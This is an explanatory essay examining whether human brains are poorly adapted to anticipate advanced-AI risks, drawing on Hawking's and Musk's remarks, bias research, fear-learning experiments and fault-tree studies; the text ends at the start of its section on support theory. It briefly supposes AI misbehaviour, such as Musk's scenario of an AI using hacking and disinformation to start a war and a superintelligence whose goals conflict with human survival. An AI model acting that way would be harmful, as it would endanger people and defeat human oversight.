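# Whether Human Brains Are Poorly Adapted to Anticipating the Risks of Advanced AI

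## What Hawking and Musk said, and the claim drawn from it

Since about 2014, well-known scientists and businesspeople have warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could one day do catastrophic harm. People who repeat the warning often add that human brains are poorly adapted to see such harm coming. They usually credit this claim to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who died in 2018, and to Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. The claim matters because if people can't count on noticing a danger from AI, a society has to prepare while nothing looks wrong instead of waiting for signs of trouble.

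A hazard is anything that can cause harm, whether or not anyone has thought of it yet. An anticipation failure is a harm, or a harmful behaviour, that people could not or did not foresee well enough to prepare for. Three kinds of AI system are at issue. A language model is a system trained on text to produce text, and today's AI assistants are built on such models. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. A superintelligence would greatly exceed human performance in nearly every intellectual task. Language models and AI agents are already in daily use, but Hawking and Musk mostly had in mind superintelligence, which does not yet exist.

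### Hawking

Hawking's fullest early statement is *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence'* (2014), an article he wrote for The Independent with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The film *Transcendence* was in cinemas, and the four warned readers not to dismiss intelligent machines as science fiction. They took up Irving Good's 1965 idea that a machine with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design. Such a machine, they wrote, might outwit financial markets, manipulate political leaders and develop "weapons we cannot even understand". They then asked readers to imagine a message from a superior alien civilisation saying it would arrive in a few decades. They argued that nobody would reply that we'll leave the lights on, but that humanity was treating AI in more or less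 that way.

As evidence of complacency, they named four non-profit institutes and said that little serious research went on outside such places. This is a complaint about a lack of effort and doesn't depend on any theory of the brain. If anything, the alien story is evidence against the claim that our brains are poorly adapted to anticipating such risks, since it only works because readers can tell at once how they would react to a superior intelligence with an arrival date.

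That December, Hawking told the BBC that full AI would redesign itself ever faster and that humans, "who are limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete" (*Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, 2014). This remark is probably the source of much of the claim's evolutionary language. But Hawking was explaining why humans would lose a competition with AI, which could happen even if they foresaw it perfectly. The comment in the same report that comes closest to describing a limit on foresight is from an optimist, Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot. He said that nobody can quite know whether a machine that exceeds human intelligence would help people without limit, sideline them, or conceivably destroy them.

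Hawking came closest to the modern claim in a March 2017 interview with *The Times* of London. Sulleyman (2017), in *Without a 'world government' technology will destroy us, says Stephen Hawking*, quotes him as saying that aggression had helped people survive, that Darwinian evolution had fixed it in our genes, and that with modern technology it "may destroy us all by nuclear or biological war". Biologists would call this an evolutionary mismatch, in which a trait that served ancestors in their surroundings serves their descendants badly in new ones. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stephen Hawking calls for 'world government' to stop a robot uprising* quotes him from the same interview as saying that people must be "quicker to identify such threats", perhaps through some form of world government, and lists AI among the global threats that worried him. Together, the two passages contain most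 of the modern claim, but Hawking gave no evolutionary reason for slowness in identifying threats. He finished by calling himself an optimist who thought that people would rise to the challenge.

His other remarks concern the danger itself, or the wisdom needed to handle it. In 2015 he described the future as a race between technology's growing power and "the wisdom with which we use it", as quoted in Manchester University's *Worries Hawking*. The same year, Sulleyman reports, he told Reddit users that the risk lay in AI's competence, not malice, just as people who build a hydroelectric scheme flood an anthill without bearing the ants a grudge. In his last book he warned that AI could develop a will in conflict with ours, according to the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018).

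### Musk

Musk spoke more directly about psychology. At a meeting of US state governors on 15 July 2017, the governor of Nevada asked him whether robots would take everyone's jobs. Musk replied that he kept sounding the alarm, but that until people see robots killing people in the street, "they don't know how to react, because it seems so ethereal". The e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview* gives his full answer.

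Most of Musk's answer, however, was about institutions. He said that governments normally set up an agency only years after many bad things have happened and the public has protested, and that companies resist throughout. A firm that holds back from building AI expects a rival to crush it. These pressures would delay a response even if people had perfect foresight. Musk could also picture a hazard without killer robots. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'* (Morris, 2017) reports his scenario of an AI that uses hacking and disinformation to start a war and so raise the value of defence investments. NPR's *Elon Musk warns governors artificial intelligence poses existential risk* (2017) reports critics' view that he was promoting his brand. That may be so, but it doesn't settle whether he was right about how people react.

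In March 2018, at the SXSW festival in Texas, Musk was asked why he disagreed with more cheerful experts. Reports of his answer differ slightly in wording. SecurityBrief Asia's *Musk says AI 'more dangerous than nukes'* reports him saying that clever people define themselves by their intelligence, dislike the thought of a much smarter machine, and "just discount the idea". The Drum (2018) reports that he called this wishful thinking. MedCity News quotes a more general remark: "In general we are dumber than we think we are. By a lot." That is the closest he came to a statement about human minds as such, but it concerns conceit. Wounded pride should distort experts' judgment most, whereas a badly adapted brain would affect everyone. According to SXSW (2018), he also said that AI was improving at an exponential rate and could do far more than almost anyone knew, which suggests that part of the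 problem is missing information.

A couple of weeks before the festival, Musk had given another diagnosis, a confusion that a good explanation could clear up. He wrote on Twitter that if even the psychologist Steven Pinker could not tell narrow AI, such as the software in a car, from general AI, humanity was "in deep trouble". Schilling reproduces the message in *Elon Musk fires back at Steven Pinker over AI*.

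Journalists had reasons to group the two men together. Scientific American's *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* listed them with Bill Gates and noted that both advised the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that Tegmark co-founded and to which Musk gave $10 million. But neither man says in any of these statements that evolution left the human brain unfit to foresee what AI could do. That claim is a reconstruction that combines evolution, which Hawking used to explain defeat and aggression, with the failure to react, which Musk blamed on the danger's remoteness, slow regulators and the vanity of experts. Neither cited an experiment. The claim may still be true, but attributing it to them adds no evidence for it.

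### Who argued it outright

Others did make the argument, including the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in a 2008 book chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*. He drew on the psychology of heuristics and biases. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that gives quick and usually adequate answers, and a cognitive bias is an error of judgment that leans the same way across people or occasions. In his first example, people are asked whether more English words begin with R or have R as their third letter. Most choose the beginning, because "rope" comes to mind more easily than "park", but the third position is more common. Yudkowsky argued that people judge dangers by the same shortcut. Since humanity has never gone through an extinction, the possibility of one does not come to mind easily, and people are likely to underrate it.

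People who repeat the argument often leave out two of his qualifications. He admitted that no experimental literature yet existed on how people think about existential risks in particular, so he was extrapolating from research on floods, insurance and quiz questions. He also warned against using psychology to win arguments about fact. How fast a machine's intelligence would grow is a technical question, and diagnosing the other side's biases can't answer it. He hardly discusses evolution in the chapter, remarking only in passing that our ancestors had no moving pictures, so whatever they saw with their own eyes was true, and that films may therefore influence our forecasts.

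The neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris (2016) made the claim in a TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* He described "a failure of intuition", which he defined as a failure to detect a certain kind of danger. As evidence, he said that people would not enjoy a talk about their grandchildren probably starving in a global famine, but they find it rather cool to hear that AI may destroy their grandchildren. Harris admitted that he could not summon the right emotion himself. Later in the talk he gave a reason for concern that does not depend on people feeling too little. Electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine no cleverer than a team of university researchers would do some 20,000 years of human-level work in a week. He asked how anyone could understand such a mind, let alone constrain it.

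The evolutionary version of the claim appears in plain words only in more recent and more popular writing. In February 2026 a *Psychology Today* column, which QOSHE republished as *Our Evolutionary Blindness to the AI Revolution* (2026), traced the problem to brains that evolved to spot a snake in the grass or an angry face and cannot see exponential change or abstract risk. Its main example is Moltbook, a website where 1.5 million AI agents had gathered to post and debate while most people had no idea of it. The example is weak because people can be unaware of news that they are able to grasp. The column also says that roughly 17,000 humans turned out to control those agents, about 88 each, which makes the site a good deal less alien than it looked.

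### Three readings of the claim

Harris and the others run together three claims that need different evidence.

One reading is evolutionary mismatch in the strict sense, that natural selection shaped human alarm to respond to dangers such as predators and hostile strangers, and software doesn't trigger it. Experiments on which dangers people detect and learn fastest can test whether alarm works this way. Evidence against this reading would be that people learn to fear modern dangers as readily as ancient ones, or that their slowness to react to AI depends on their incentives and information and not on how little the danger resembles a predator. Differences between people are also a difficulty for it. Hawking, Musk, Carpenter and Pinker had brains with the same evolutionary history but reached different views, so that history can at most make anticipation hard, not impossible.

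The claim about general bias does not depend on how human brains evolved. Yudkowsky describes a study in which Alpert and Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answer to a general-knowledge question. Of 1,000 true answers, 426 fell outside the ranges, when only about 20 should have. The questions were neither frightening nor novel. People are generally overconfident, and this would affect their judgments about AI too. *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk*, a passage cut from a 2018 draft on AI safety research, applies the idea of general bias to developers, who may overestimate their control over a system or grow fond of it through long exposure.

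Several findings could undermine this reading. The biases might not replicate in other laboratories. According to the same passage, many did not, which is why it uses only those with a better record. The biases might also go away with practice. In a second experiment by Alpert and Raiffa, after feedback and a long explanation, the share of answers outside the range fell from 34% to 19%, still far above 2%. Or the errors might lean towards too much fear. People in one study that Yudkowsky cites wrongly thought homicide was a more frequent cause of death than diabetes, and people who make this mistake could just as well overestimate the danger of killer robots.

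Another claim is that no mind can fully predict a smarter one. If you could work out every move a smarter mind would make, you would be as capable as it is. Carpenter's comment, Harris's arithmetic and Hawking's remark about incomprehensible weapons all fit this claim. If this is the problem, "poorly adapted" is the wrong phrase, because any mind of human-level intelligence would have the same limit, even one without human biases. Evidence that partial prediction is enough would count against this view. For example, a client who cannot follow her accountant's reasoning can still predict that her tax return will arrive on time and in her favour, which is all she needs for most purposes.

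The remedies also differ. Training and calculation can reduce a bias, and instruments can substitute for a missing instinct. None of these removes a limit that applies to every mind, so the remaining options are to restrict what such a system can do or not to build it.

### The four steps of anticipation

"Anticipating a risk" covers several abilities, and a person can have some without the others. Suppose a woman sees a few wasps slip under her roof tiles in May.

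1. *Imagining the hazard.* She has to think of a nest, which she cannot see.
2. *Judging how soon and how large it will be.* A nest with a few dozen wasps in spring may hold thousands by August. If she expects it to stay about as it is, she will put the matter off.
3. *Predicting what the agent behind it will do.* The agent is whatever does the acting, in this case the wasps. They may ignore her for weeks and then attack when somebody leans a ladder against the wall. Asking what she would do in their place won't tell her.
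4. *Reacting in time.* She has to pay a pest controller in May, when nobody has had a sting and the money could go on something else.

Failing at any one step is enough to spoil the result. She may understand wasps thoroughly and still put off the phone call. Hawking's and Musk's remarks also concern different steps. Weapons that nobody can understand are hard to imagine, an exponential rate of improvement is hard to judge, and a danger that seems "ethereal" is hard to react to. Evidence that people are bad at one step is only weak evidence that they are bad at the others.

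She can also make two kinds of mistake. One is a miss, where she assumes the wasps are passing through but there is a nest, and the other is a false alarm, where she calls the pest controller about a few harmless hoverflies. Someone who panics at every striped insect will never miss a nest but will pay for many useless visits, so even a long list of missed dangers cannot show by itself how well a person anticipates danger.

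## Which dangers human brains evolved to notice

If natural selection shaped what alarms people, they should learn to fear ancient dangers more easily than modern ones, even when the modern ones kill more people. Psychologists have tested this part of the mismatch claim since the 1970s.

### Fears that come easily

Many people have a phobia of snakes, but hardly anyone has one of electrical outlets. In 1971 the psychologist Martin Seligman proposed that such differences arise from "preparedness", an inherited readiness to learn certain fears quickly, which evolved because ancestors who soon learned to fear snakes or heights had an advantage over those who didn't. In his account, a child still has to learn to fear snakes, but needs only slight evidence to do so.

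Öhman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, built this idea into a theory of a "fear module", a brain system centred on the amygdala. They argue that the module responds most readily to ancestral threats, that it can start before a person is aware of the threat, and that conscious reasoning does little to stop it. People can also learn to fear arbitrary things, but those fears should take longer to learn or fade sooner. The theory would therefore predict that alarm about AI is slow to develop and easily lost, which is a weaker claim than that people can't recognise the danger.

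Surveys of phobias mostly fit the theory. In studies from London, Sri Lanka and Scotland, raters scored the fears of about 200 patients by how dangerous the feared thing would have been to people before modern technology. Most fears scored four or five out of five. But Öhman and Mineka also cite a study that used a different method and reached somewhat different conclusions. Surveys also can't show whether a fear is inherited or learned, because patients have heard stories about snakes all their lives.

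Experiments on people are also inconclusive. Researchers typically show volunteers pictures, follow some with a mild electric shock, and measure the skin's response. Once the shocks stop, the response to snakes and spiders usually fades more slowly than the response to flowers and mushrooms, though some attempts to repeat this have failed. The skin response may reflect attention rather than fear, and ethical rules prevent researchers from giving volunteers a real phobia.

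Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, avoided these problems by using laboratory-reared monkeys that had never seen snakes or flowers. Each monkey learned to reach over an open plastic box, and whatever was inside it, to take food from a ledge behind. It then watched videotapes of another monkey in the same situation. The monkey on the tape reached calmly over wooden blocks, but when the box held a toy snake, it left the food alone and showed intense fear for a minute. For a second group, the researchers edited the same footage so that the monkey seemed to be afraid of silk flowers.

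Twenty-two monkeys each took part in twelve sessions. Those that watched the snake version became afraid of toy snakes, but those that watched the flower version did not become afraid of flowers. In a follow-up experiment, monkeys learned to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit.

In an earlier experiment, Cook and Mineka used toy snakes or flowers to signal that food was coming. The monkeys learned about both at fairly similar speeds, which suggests that they don't simply ignore flowers. More awkwardly for the paper, the researchers say in a footnote that they also tested the monkeys in a second apparatus but left out the details, partly because some of those results fell just short of statistical significance.

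The bigger limitation for the argument about AI is that the experiments compared ancient dangers with flowers and rabbits, which are harmless. The results suggest that monkeys learn to fear an ancient danger more easily than a harmless object, but they don't show how quickly monkeys would learn to fear a modern danger.

*The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) reviews experiments in which volunteers saw pictures, received occasional shocks, and then estimated how often the two had gone together. They overestimated how often shocks accompanied pictures of snakes or spiders, but not pictures of damaged electrical outlets, even though an outlet is much more likely to give a shock. These experiments are better evidence for mismatch than the monkey experiments, because they compare an ancient danger with a modern one.

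Even a prepared fear depends on what others do. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* describes another experiment by Mineka and Cook, in which monkeys first watched a calm monkey with a snake. When they later watched a frightened one, they learned less fear than usual, or none. If watching a calm companion can suppress the fear of snakes, then people may be calm about a new technology because they see everyone around them using it calmly, an explanation that doesn't depend on any difference between ancient and modern dangers.

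### Why evolved alarms go off too often

Some of the same researchers argue that evolution made people too easily frightened. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle. It makes sense to put up with a smoke detector that often goes off over burnt toast, because missing a single fire can be fatal.

How many false alarms are worth accepting follows from a short calculation. Suppose an impala hears a rustle behind a bush.

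- *p* is the probability that the rustle comes from a lion.
- *F* is the cost of a false alarm, meaning the energy that the impala wastes by running from nothing.
- *M* is the cost of a miss, meaning how much worse off the impala is if it stays when there is a lion than if it had run.

If the impala runs, its expected loss from error is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it stays, its expected loss is *p* × *M*. Running is therefore the better choice when

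*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The threshold is 50% when the two errors are equally harmful. If *F* is 1 and *M* is 1,000, it falls to 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so the impala should run even if the rustle is almost certainly harmless.

Nesse derives the same rule slightly differently in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005). He counts the energy used in running whether or not there is a lion, so he divides the loss from the defence by the loss from the harm. In his example, fleeing uses 300 kilocalories and an attack would lose the animal 300,000, which again gives a threshold of 0.1%. An animal that flees at exactly that threshold will flee from nothing 999 times out of 1,000. In *The smoke detector principle* (2018), he assumes the loss from an attack is only 100 times the loss from fleeing, which raises the threshold to 1%.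 He recalls in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry* that he didn't believe his calculations at first.

The figure of 999 in 1,000 applies only to the faintest rustle that justifies running, and a louder one is more likely to be a lion. Nesse also works out a case with the same ratio between the harm of an attack and the effort of fleeing. In this case, one cue in ten comes from a real danger, the animal can tell dangerous cues from harmless ones fairly well, and 89% of flights are false alarms. Both figures are illustrations, because Nesse could find no measurements of how real and false cues are distributed for any biological defence.

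Error management theory extends this reasoning from reflexes to beliefs. Haselton and Nettle argue that wherever one kind of mistake regularly harmed our ancestors more than the other, selection favoured a bias towards the less harmful mistake. In their model, if there are nine sticks for every snake and missing a snake is fifty times as harmful as jumping away from a stick, a person should jump even when the object looks over five times more typical of a stick than of a snake. Hearing shows a bias in the predicted direction. In experiments with loudspeakers moving along cables, listeners judged a sound that was growing louder to be closer than a fading one at the same distance.

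The theory also predicts bias in the other direction. If snakes are rare and their bites mild, it is best to err towards seeing sticks. Haselton and Nettle explain some human optimism in a similar way. They suggest that people overestimate their control over events because trying and failing usually did our ancestors little harm, while giving up could lose them a real opportunity. This may be the most interesting part of the theory for AI, because if a single failure of an advanced system could be ruinous, confidence that once helped our ancestors would become harmful. But this is a conjecture. The theory can explain both fear and overconfidence, so without independent estimates of how much each mistake harmed our ancestors, it can fit any bias after the fact.

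A false alarm is not by itself a sign of mismatch. *Darwinian medicine and mental disorders* (Nesse, 2006) lists novel environments and defences that are useful but have drawbacks as separate reasons why people are vulnerable to disease. Nesse's 2005 paper gives a clearer example of a defence that fails in new conditions. When a heart pumps too weakly, the change in pressure makes the kidneys retain fluid. This is the right response to dehydration, by far the most likely cause of low pressure in the past, but it makes heart failure worse.

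The smoke detector principle therefore predicts many false alarms about dangers whose cues an animal can detect. It makes no prediction about other dangers, because an animal that gets no cue has no reason to raise its estimate of *p*, the probability that the danger is present. Similarly, a smoke detector doesn't respond to carbon monoxide, and making it more sensitive to smoke would cause more false alarms from toast without helping it detect the gas.

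The rule also depends on a false alarm doing little harm. Jumping away from a stick does almost none, but halting a useful technology might do a great deal. If *F* is 100 instead of 1 and *M* is still 1,000, the threshold rises from about 0.1% to about 9%. Someone who thinks a precaution against AI is worth taking has to defend estimates of both *F* and *M*, because neither can be inferred from the example of the lion.

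### Gilbert's four triggers

*If Only Gay Sex Caused Global Warming* (2006), a Los Angeles Times essay by the Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert, is the best-known account of which hazards give the cues that human brains evolved to notice. Gilbert asked why Americans spent billions on preventing terrorism and "essentially nothing" on preventing global warming. The essay reached people worried about AI within three days, when Tyler Emerson (2006) forwarded it from a discussion list on existential risks to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman intelligence.

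Gilbert argued that the brain responds to threats with four features.

1. *An agent with intent.* People are obsessed with what other people are planning. That is why, he wrote, they worry more about anthrax, which kills roughly nobody in a year, than about influenza, which kills a quarter to half a million.
2. *Moral offence.* Disgust and outrage make people act. Every society has moral rules about food and sex, but none has a rule about the chemistry of the atmosphere.
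3. *Immediacy.* A person ducks a baseball within milliseconds. The ability to respond to a danger that is still years away is much newer and less reliable.
4. *Sudden change.* If a refrigerator's hum rose in pitch over several weeks, nobody would notice. Los Angeles drivers put up with traffic that would have caused an uproar if it had arrived in one day.

AI hazards differ widely on these features, as four examples show.

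| Hazard | Agent with intent | Moral offence | Immediacy | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal clones a woman's voice and phones her father for money | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hiring software rejects good applicants for a bad reason | No | Yes, if anyone finds out | For the applicants, who may never know | No |
| Officials leave more and more decisions to AI | No | Little | No | No |
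| A superintelligence pursues a goal that conflicts with human survival | Depends on how people picture it | Depends on how people picture it | No | Possibly, when it is too late |

The voice scam fits every trigger Gilbert describes, because the criminal is human, the cruelty is familiar, and the call is happening now. If he is right, people should react to it strongly, and the use of AI should not prevent that.

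The hiring software is harder to notice, because it has no villain and its victims can't compare their experiences. Once a journalist shows that it has been rejecting women, though, people already have a moral rule that applies. What offends people morally is therefore less fixed than Gilbert's joke about atmospheric chemistry suggests. People's rules about cheating and unfairness can apply to what a neural network does, even though they have no rules about its inner workings.

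When officials rely on AI a little more each month, the danger grows gradually. No single step is shocking, and each may be an improvement. If Gilbert is right, this is the hazard people are most likely to miss.

Superintelligence is difficult to classify because it could fit Gilbert's first trigger or fail it, depending on how it is described. Films give it a voice and a plan, and Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety* argues that AI sets off an evolved wariness of unknown agents. Hawking, however, described a superintelligence that would harm people without malice, much as engineers might flood an anthill.

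Gilbert's account predicts that people will notice some of AI's dangers, but that fraud and killer robots will alarm the public more readily than gradual dependence on AI, regardless of which does more damage.

His evidence is thin, however. The essay is a newspaper article and cites no experiments. It compares terrorism with warming, but the two also differ in what a response would cost and who would pay for it. The Los Angeles Times' *We are the villain* (2006) printed a letter from Marc Tannenhaus, a reader, who pointed out that Europeans paid more than twice as much for petrol, bought more efficient cars and drove less. Prices, policy or habit explain that difference better than an inherited trait.

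### Modern threats and learned fears

If people evolved to notice ancient dangers, they should find them faster than modern ones in a crowded scene. Psychologists test this with visual search, in which volunteers look at a grid of pictures and press a key as soon as they spot one that differs from the rest. *The Detection of Fear-Relevant Stimuli*, by Elaine Fox, Laura Griggs and Elias Mouchlianitis (2007), found that volunteers detected guns as efficiently as snakes, and that both drew attention more effectively than flowers, mushrooms and toasters. *Snakes, Spiders, Guns, and Syringes*, by Isabelle Blanchette (2006), also found no advantage for ancient threats over modern ones.

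These results count against the idea that only ancestral dangers get priority. They don't refute preparedness, which concerns how much evidence a person needs to learn a fear, because adult volunteers have had decades to learn what a gun does. People can also learn to spot a gun by its shape, whereas a software flaw usually gives them nothing to look at.

People can learn to be cautious about something as abstract as a word, though. Haselton and Nettle describe an experiment in which people watched a researcher fill two bottles from the same box of sugar. One label read "table sugar" and the other "NOT sodium cyanide". People preferred the bottle labeled "table sugar", even though they knew both held sugar. The instinct to avoid contaminated food may be very old, but people had to learn what "sodium cyanide" meant before the words could trigger it.

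Fear of something new can also pass from parent to child. Dubi, Rapee and colleagues (2008) had mothers react with alarm or pleasure to toys in front of their toddlers. The toddlers grew wary of the toys their mothers had reacted to with alarm, whether these were snakes and spiders or flowers and mushrooms. This is the opposite of the monkey result, and it is more direct evidence about humans. Crows can also learn what to fear by watching others. *What can other animals tell us about human social cognition?* gives the example of young crows that learned to fear distinctive rubber masks, which crows did not evolve to fear, after watching people in those masks capture their parents.

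### How much of the mismatch claim has been tested

Research on learning offers the best support for evolutionary mismatch. People and monkeys seem to need less evidence to treat some ancient cues as dangerous than they need for other cues, though the toddlers studied are an exception. The evidence that modern dangers escape attention is much weaker, because guns and syringes do attract attention.

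None of these experiments used an AI hazard. Extending their results from threats such as snakes to AI requires two further claims, both plausible but not yet established. The first is that AI hazards lack the cues that set off alarm, which is true of some of them but false of the voice scam. The second is that the missing cues explain why people do little, when they may simply lack information or have a financial interest in the outcome.

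Evolutionary stories are also easy to make up. Öhman and Mineka accept that psychologists can test evolutionary hypotheses only through their consequences, and they warn that calling something an adaptation is a dead end unless it leads to testable ideas. Researchers also have to guess at parts of the ancestral environment. *On aims and methods of psychiatry* points out that this environment was never stable and that there are signs humans are still evolving, so nobody has a definite list of the dangers humans are supposed to have evolved to notice.

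Researchers could test this directly by describing the same AI hazard to several groups, with the same probability and number of victims, but telling one group that the harm would be deliberate and another that it would be accidental, or making the change sudden for one and gradual for another. They could then ask how much each group would pay to prevent it. If people would pay more to prevent deliberate harm, that would support Gilbert's first trigger. To show that the pattern comes from evolution rather than from films, researchers would also need to find it in young children and in societies with very different stories about machines.

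## Imagining a hazard that has no precedent

People can't judge how likely a danger is until someone has thought of it. Engineers and safety officials usually start by listing things that could go wrong, then estimate how likely each one is. They know they may have forgotten something, so they often add a last line for "other causes". Experiments suggest that people give this line too little weight to make up for what the list leaves out.

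### Why a car won't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice gaps in such a list. A fault tree is a diagram in which engineers sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. The tree in this study showed why a car might not start. The full version had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". The psychologists asked college students to think of 100 trips delayed because the car wouldn't start, and to say how many of the delays each branch caused.

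Other students saw a tree with three of the six named branches missing. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover all possibilities. A student who noticed what was missing should therefore have given a much larger share to "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average answers, which come to these percentages of all starting failures:

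| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | First short tree (29 students) | Second short tree (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5 | removed | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | removed | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1 | removed | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| What "other" should have been | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

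Students who saw the full tree attributed 39% of failures to the three branches that the first short tree left out. Students who saw the short tree attributed only 6 percentage points more to "other", and they assigned most of the remaining 33 points to the branches they were shown. They blamed the battery for 43% of failures instead of 26%, although they had no additional information about batteries.

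A second experiment gave the same result. More worryingly, students who saw a short tree also thought the car was more likely to start, so leaving hazards off a list can make the whole machine look safer.

The students may simply have known too little about cars. The psychologists repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The 13 who saw the full tree gave "other" 6%. The 16 who saw the first short tree gave it 21.5%, when 44.1% would have matched their colleagues' answers. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people, which seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", while students who saw the same tree moved about 16%. Experience probably helped, though the groups were small and even the mechanics missed more than half of that share.

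The layout of the tree also affected people's estimates. When the psychologists split one branch into two, people attributed about 30% more failures to the same set of problems. Adding detail underneath a branch made little difference. Listing a hazard separately seems to increase the weight people give it more than describing it in detail does.

A car that won't start is not an ancient or frightening danger, and mechanics deal with it every day. These experiments therefore fit the claim about general bias better, and don't support the idea that evolution left people alarmed by the wrong dangers. If the claim about general bias is right, people who list AI hazards will probably make the same mistake.

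### Forgetting or trusting

The students may have answered as they did because they trusted the list, not because they failed to imagine other causes. Someone given a mechanic's list of reasons why cars don't start can reasonably assume that it includes the main ones and that anything missing is rare.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation, which they called credibility, against two others. One was availability, meaning that the missing causes don't come to mind. The other was ambiguity, meaning that people think of a missing cause but count it under one of the remaining branches. For example, a driver who thinks of a worn ignition cable might call it a battery problem because both are electrical.

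Russo and Kolzow gave volunteers cover stories that differed in credibility. They separately observed people thinking up causes for a fault, to isolate availability, and sorting causes into categories, to assess ambiguity. The volunteers had clear expectations of what a credible fault tree looks like, but credibility explained none of their underestimation of the "other" category. Availability was a problem throughout, and ambiguity added to it wherever the causes or categories were unclear.

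Telling people to be sceptical is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. Learning that a list was compiled carelessly can change the mind of a reader who merely trusted it, but it doesn't help her think of a cause that the list left out. Trust may still matter more outside the laboratory, because a minister who receives a long risk assessment from her own officials has better reason to believe it than a volunteer has to believe a psychologist's diagram.

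### What comes easily to mind

The mistake about words with R comes from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It goes wrong when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) studied such errors by asking college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 41 causes of death. In one version, they told people that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the figures for the other 40. People knew roughly which causes killed many and which killed few. But they thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about 15 times as many.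 They put deaths from botulism, a rare kind of food poisoning, at 183 a year when the true figure was 2, and deaths from diabetes at about 1,500 when the true figure was nearly 39,000.

Cautious guessing explains part of this pattern, because anyone who is unsure and guesses towards the middle will overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. Estimates also depended on the starting figure. People who first heard that electrocution killed 1,000 Americans a year gave lower estimates for most causes, in some cases only a fifth as high. But cautious guessing can't reverse the order of two causes, so it doesn't explain why people ranked homicide above diabetes.

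News coverage might explain it. Slovic and a colleague, Combs, read alternate months of two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States over a year. The papers carried about three times as many articles about homicide as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. People also gave higher estimates for the causes that got more coverage, even after Combs and Slovic allowed for the true death rates. This doesn't prove that the newspapers misled anyone, since editors also print what their readers already care about.

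Lichtenstein's team also told some volunteers explicitly to avoid these biases, but the warning didn't help.

Availability could make AI seem either more or less dangerous. Davies and Roy-Stang (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, predict that people who have just watched a film about killer robots will see AI as more dangerous, and that a film that flatters AI will have the opposite effect. They haven't tested this. If they are right, people are most likely to overlook hazards that nobody has filmed or reported.

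### Floods larger than the last one

The geographer Robert Kates described something similar years before psychologists named the heuristic. For a study published in 1962, he interviewed householders and business owners on the flood plain in LaFollette, Tennessee, which had flooded badly in 1950. He concluded that people on flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience". Recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they thought worth worrying about. Kates thought they had trouble conceiving of a much larger flood at all, rather than having considered one and decided it was unlikely.

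Even floods that shopkeepers had seen faded from their minds. In *Appreciation for a 1962 dissertation and its author Robert W. Kates (1929-2018)*, William Riebsame Travis quotes a passage about shopkeepers who stocked up on sandbags right after a flood. They gradually got rid of the sand but kept the bags, and when Kates's interviewers arrived, the shopkeepers weren't sure where the bags were.

Experts also struggled to say how bad a flood could get. Travis describes an engineering estimate of the local creek's 1,000-year flood that was about one and a half times as large as another source's figure for the maximum probable flood.

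Building dams and levees can raise the average yearly loss from floods. They stop most small floods, so people feel safe and build on the floodplain, where the rare flood that gets through then does far more damage. Yudkowsky generalizes from this, arguing that people treat the small hazards they have lived through as a limit on how large a hazard can be, and that a society well protected against minor dangers will do nothing about major ones. If he is right, a run of small AI failures that companies quickly fix could falsely reassure people.

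People do learn something from experience. Kates found that towns where residents were more certain of future floods had pumps, raised shelves or a local warning system. When there are many earlier cases, people can estimate a risk without much imagination. Slovic and colleagues report that about one new dam in 300 fails when its reservoir first fills, so an engineer can roughly estimate a new dam's risk before thinking of any cause of failure. Nobody can do that for superintelligence, because there are no earlier cases to count.

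### A formula for what people leave out

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such errors in *Support Theory* (1994). Its main idea is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, written *s*, which is the strength of the evidence for it that a person has in mind. When somebody has to choose between A and B, the judged probability of A is

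*P*(A rather than B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

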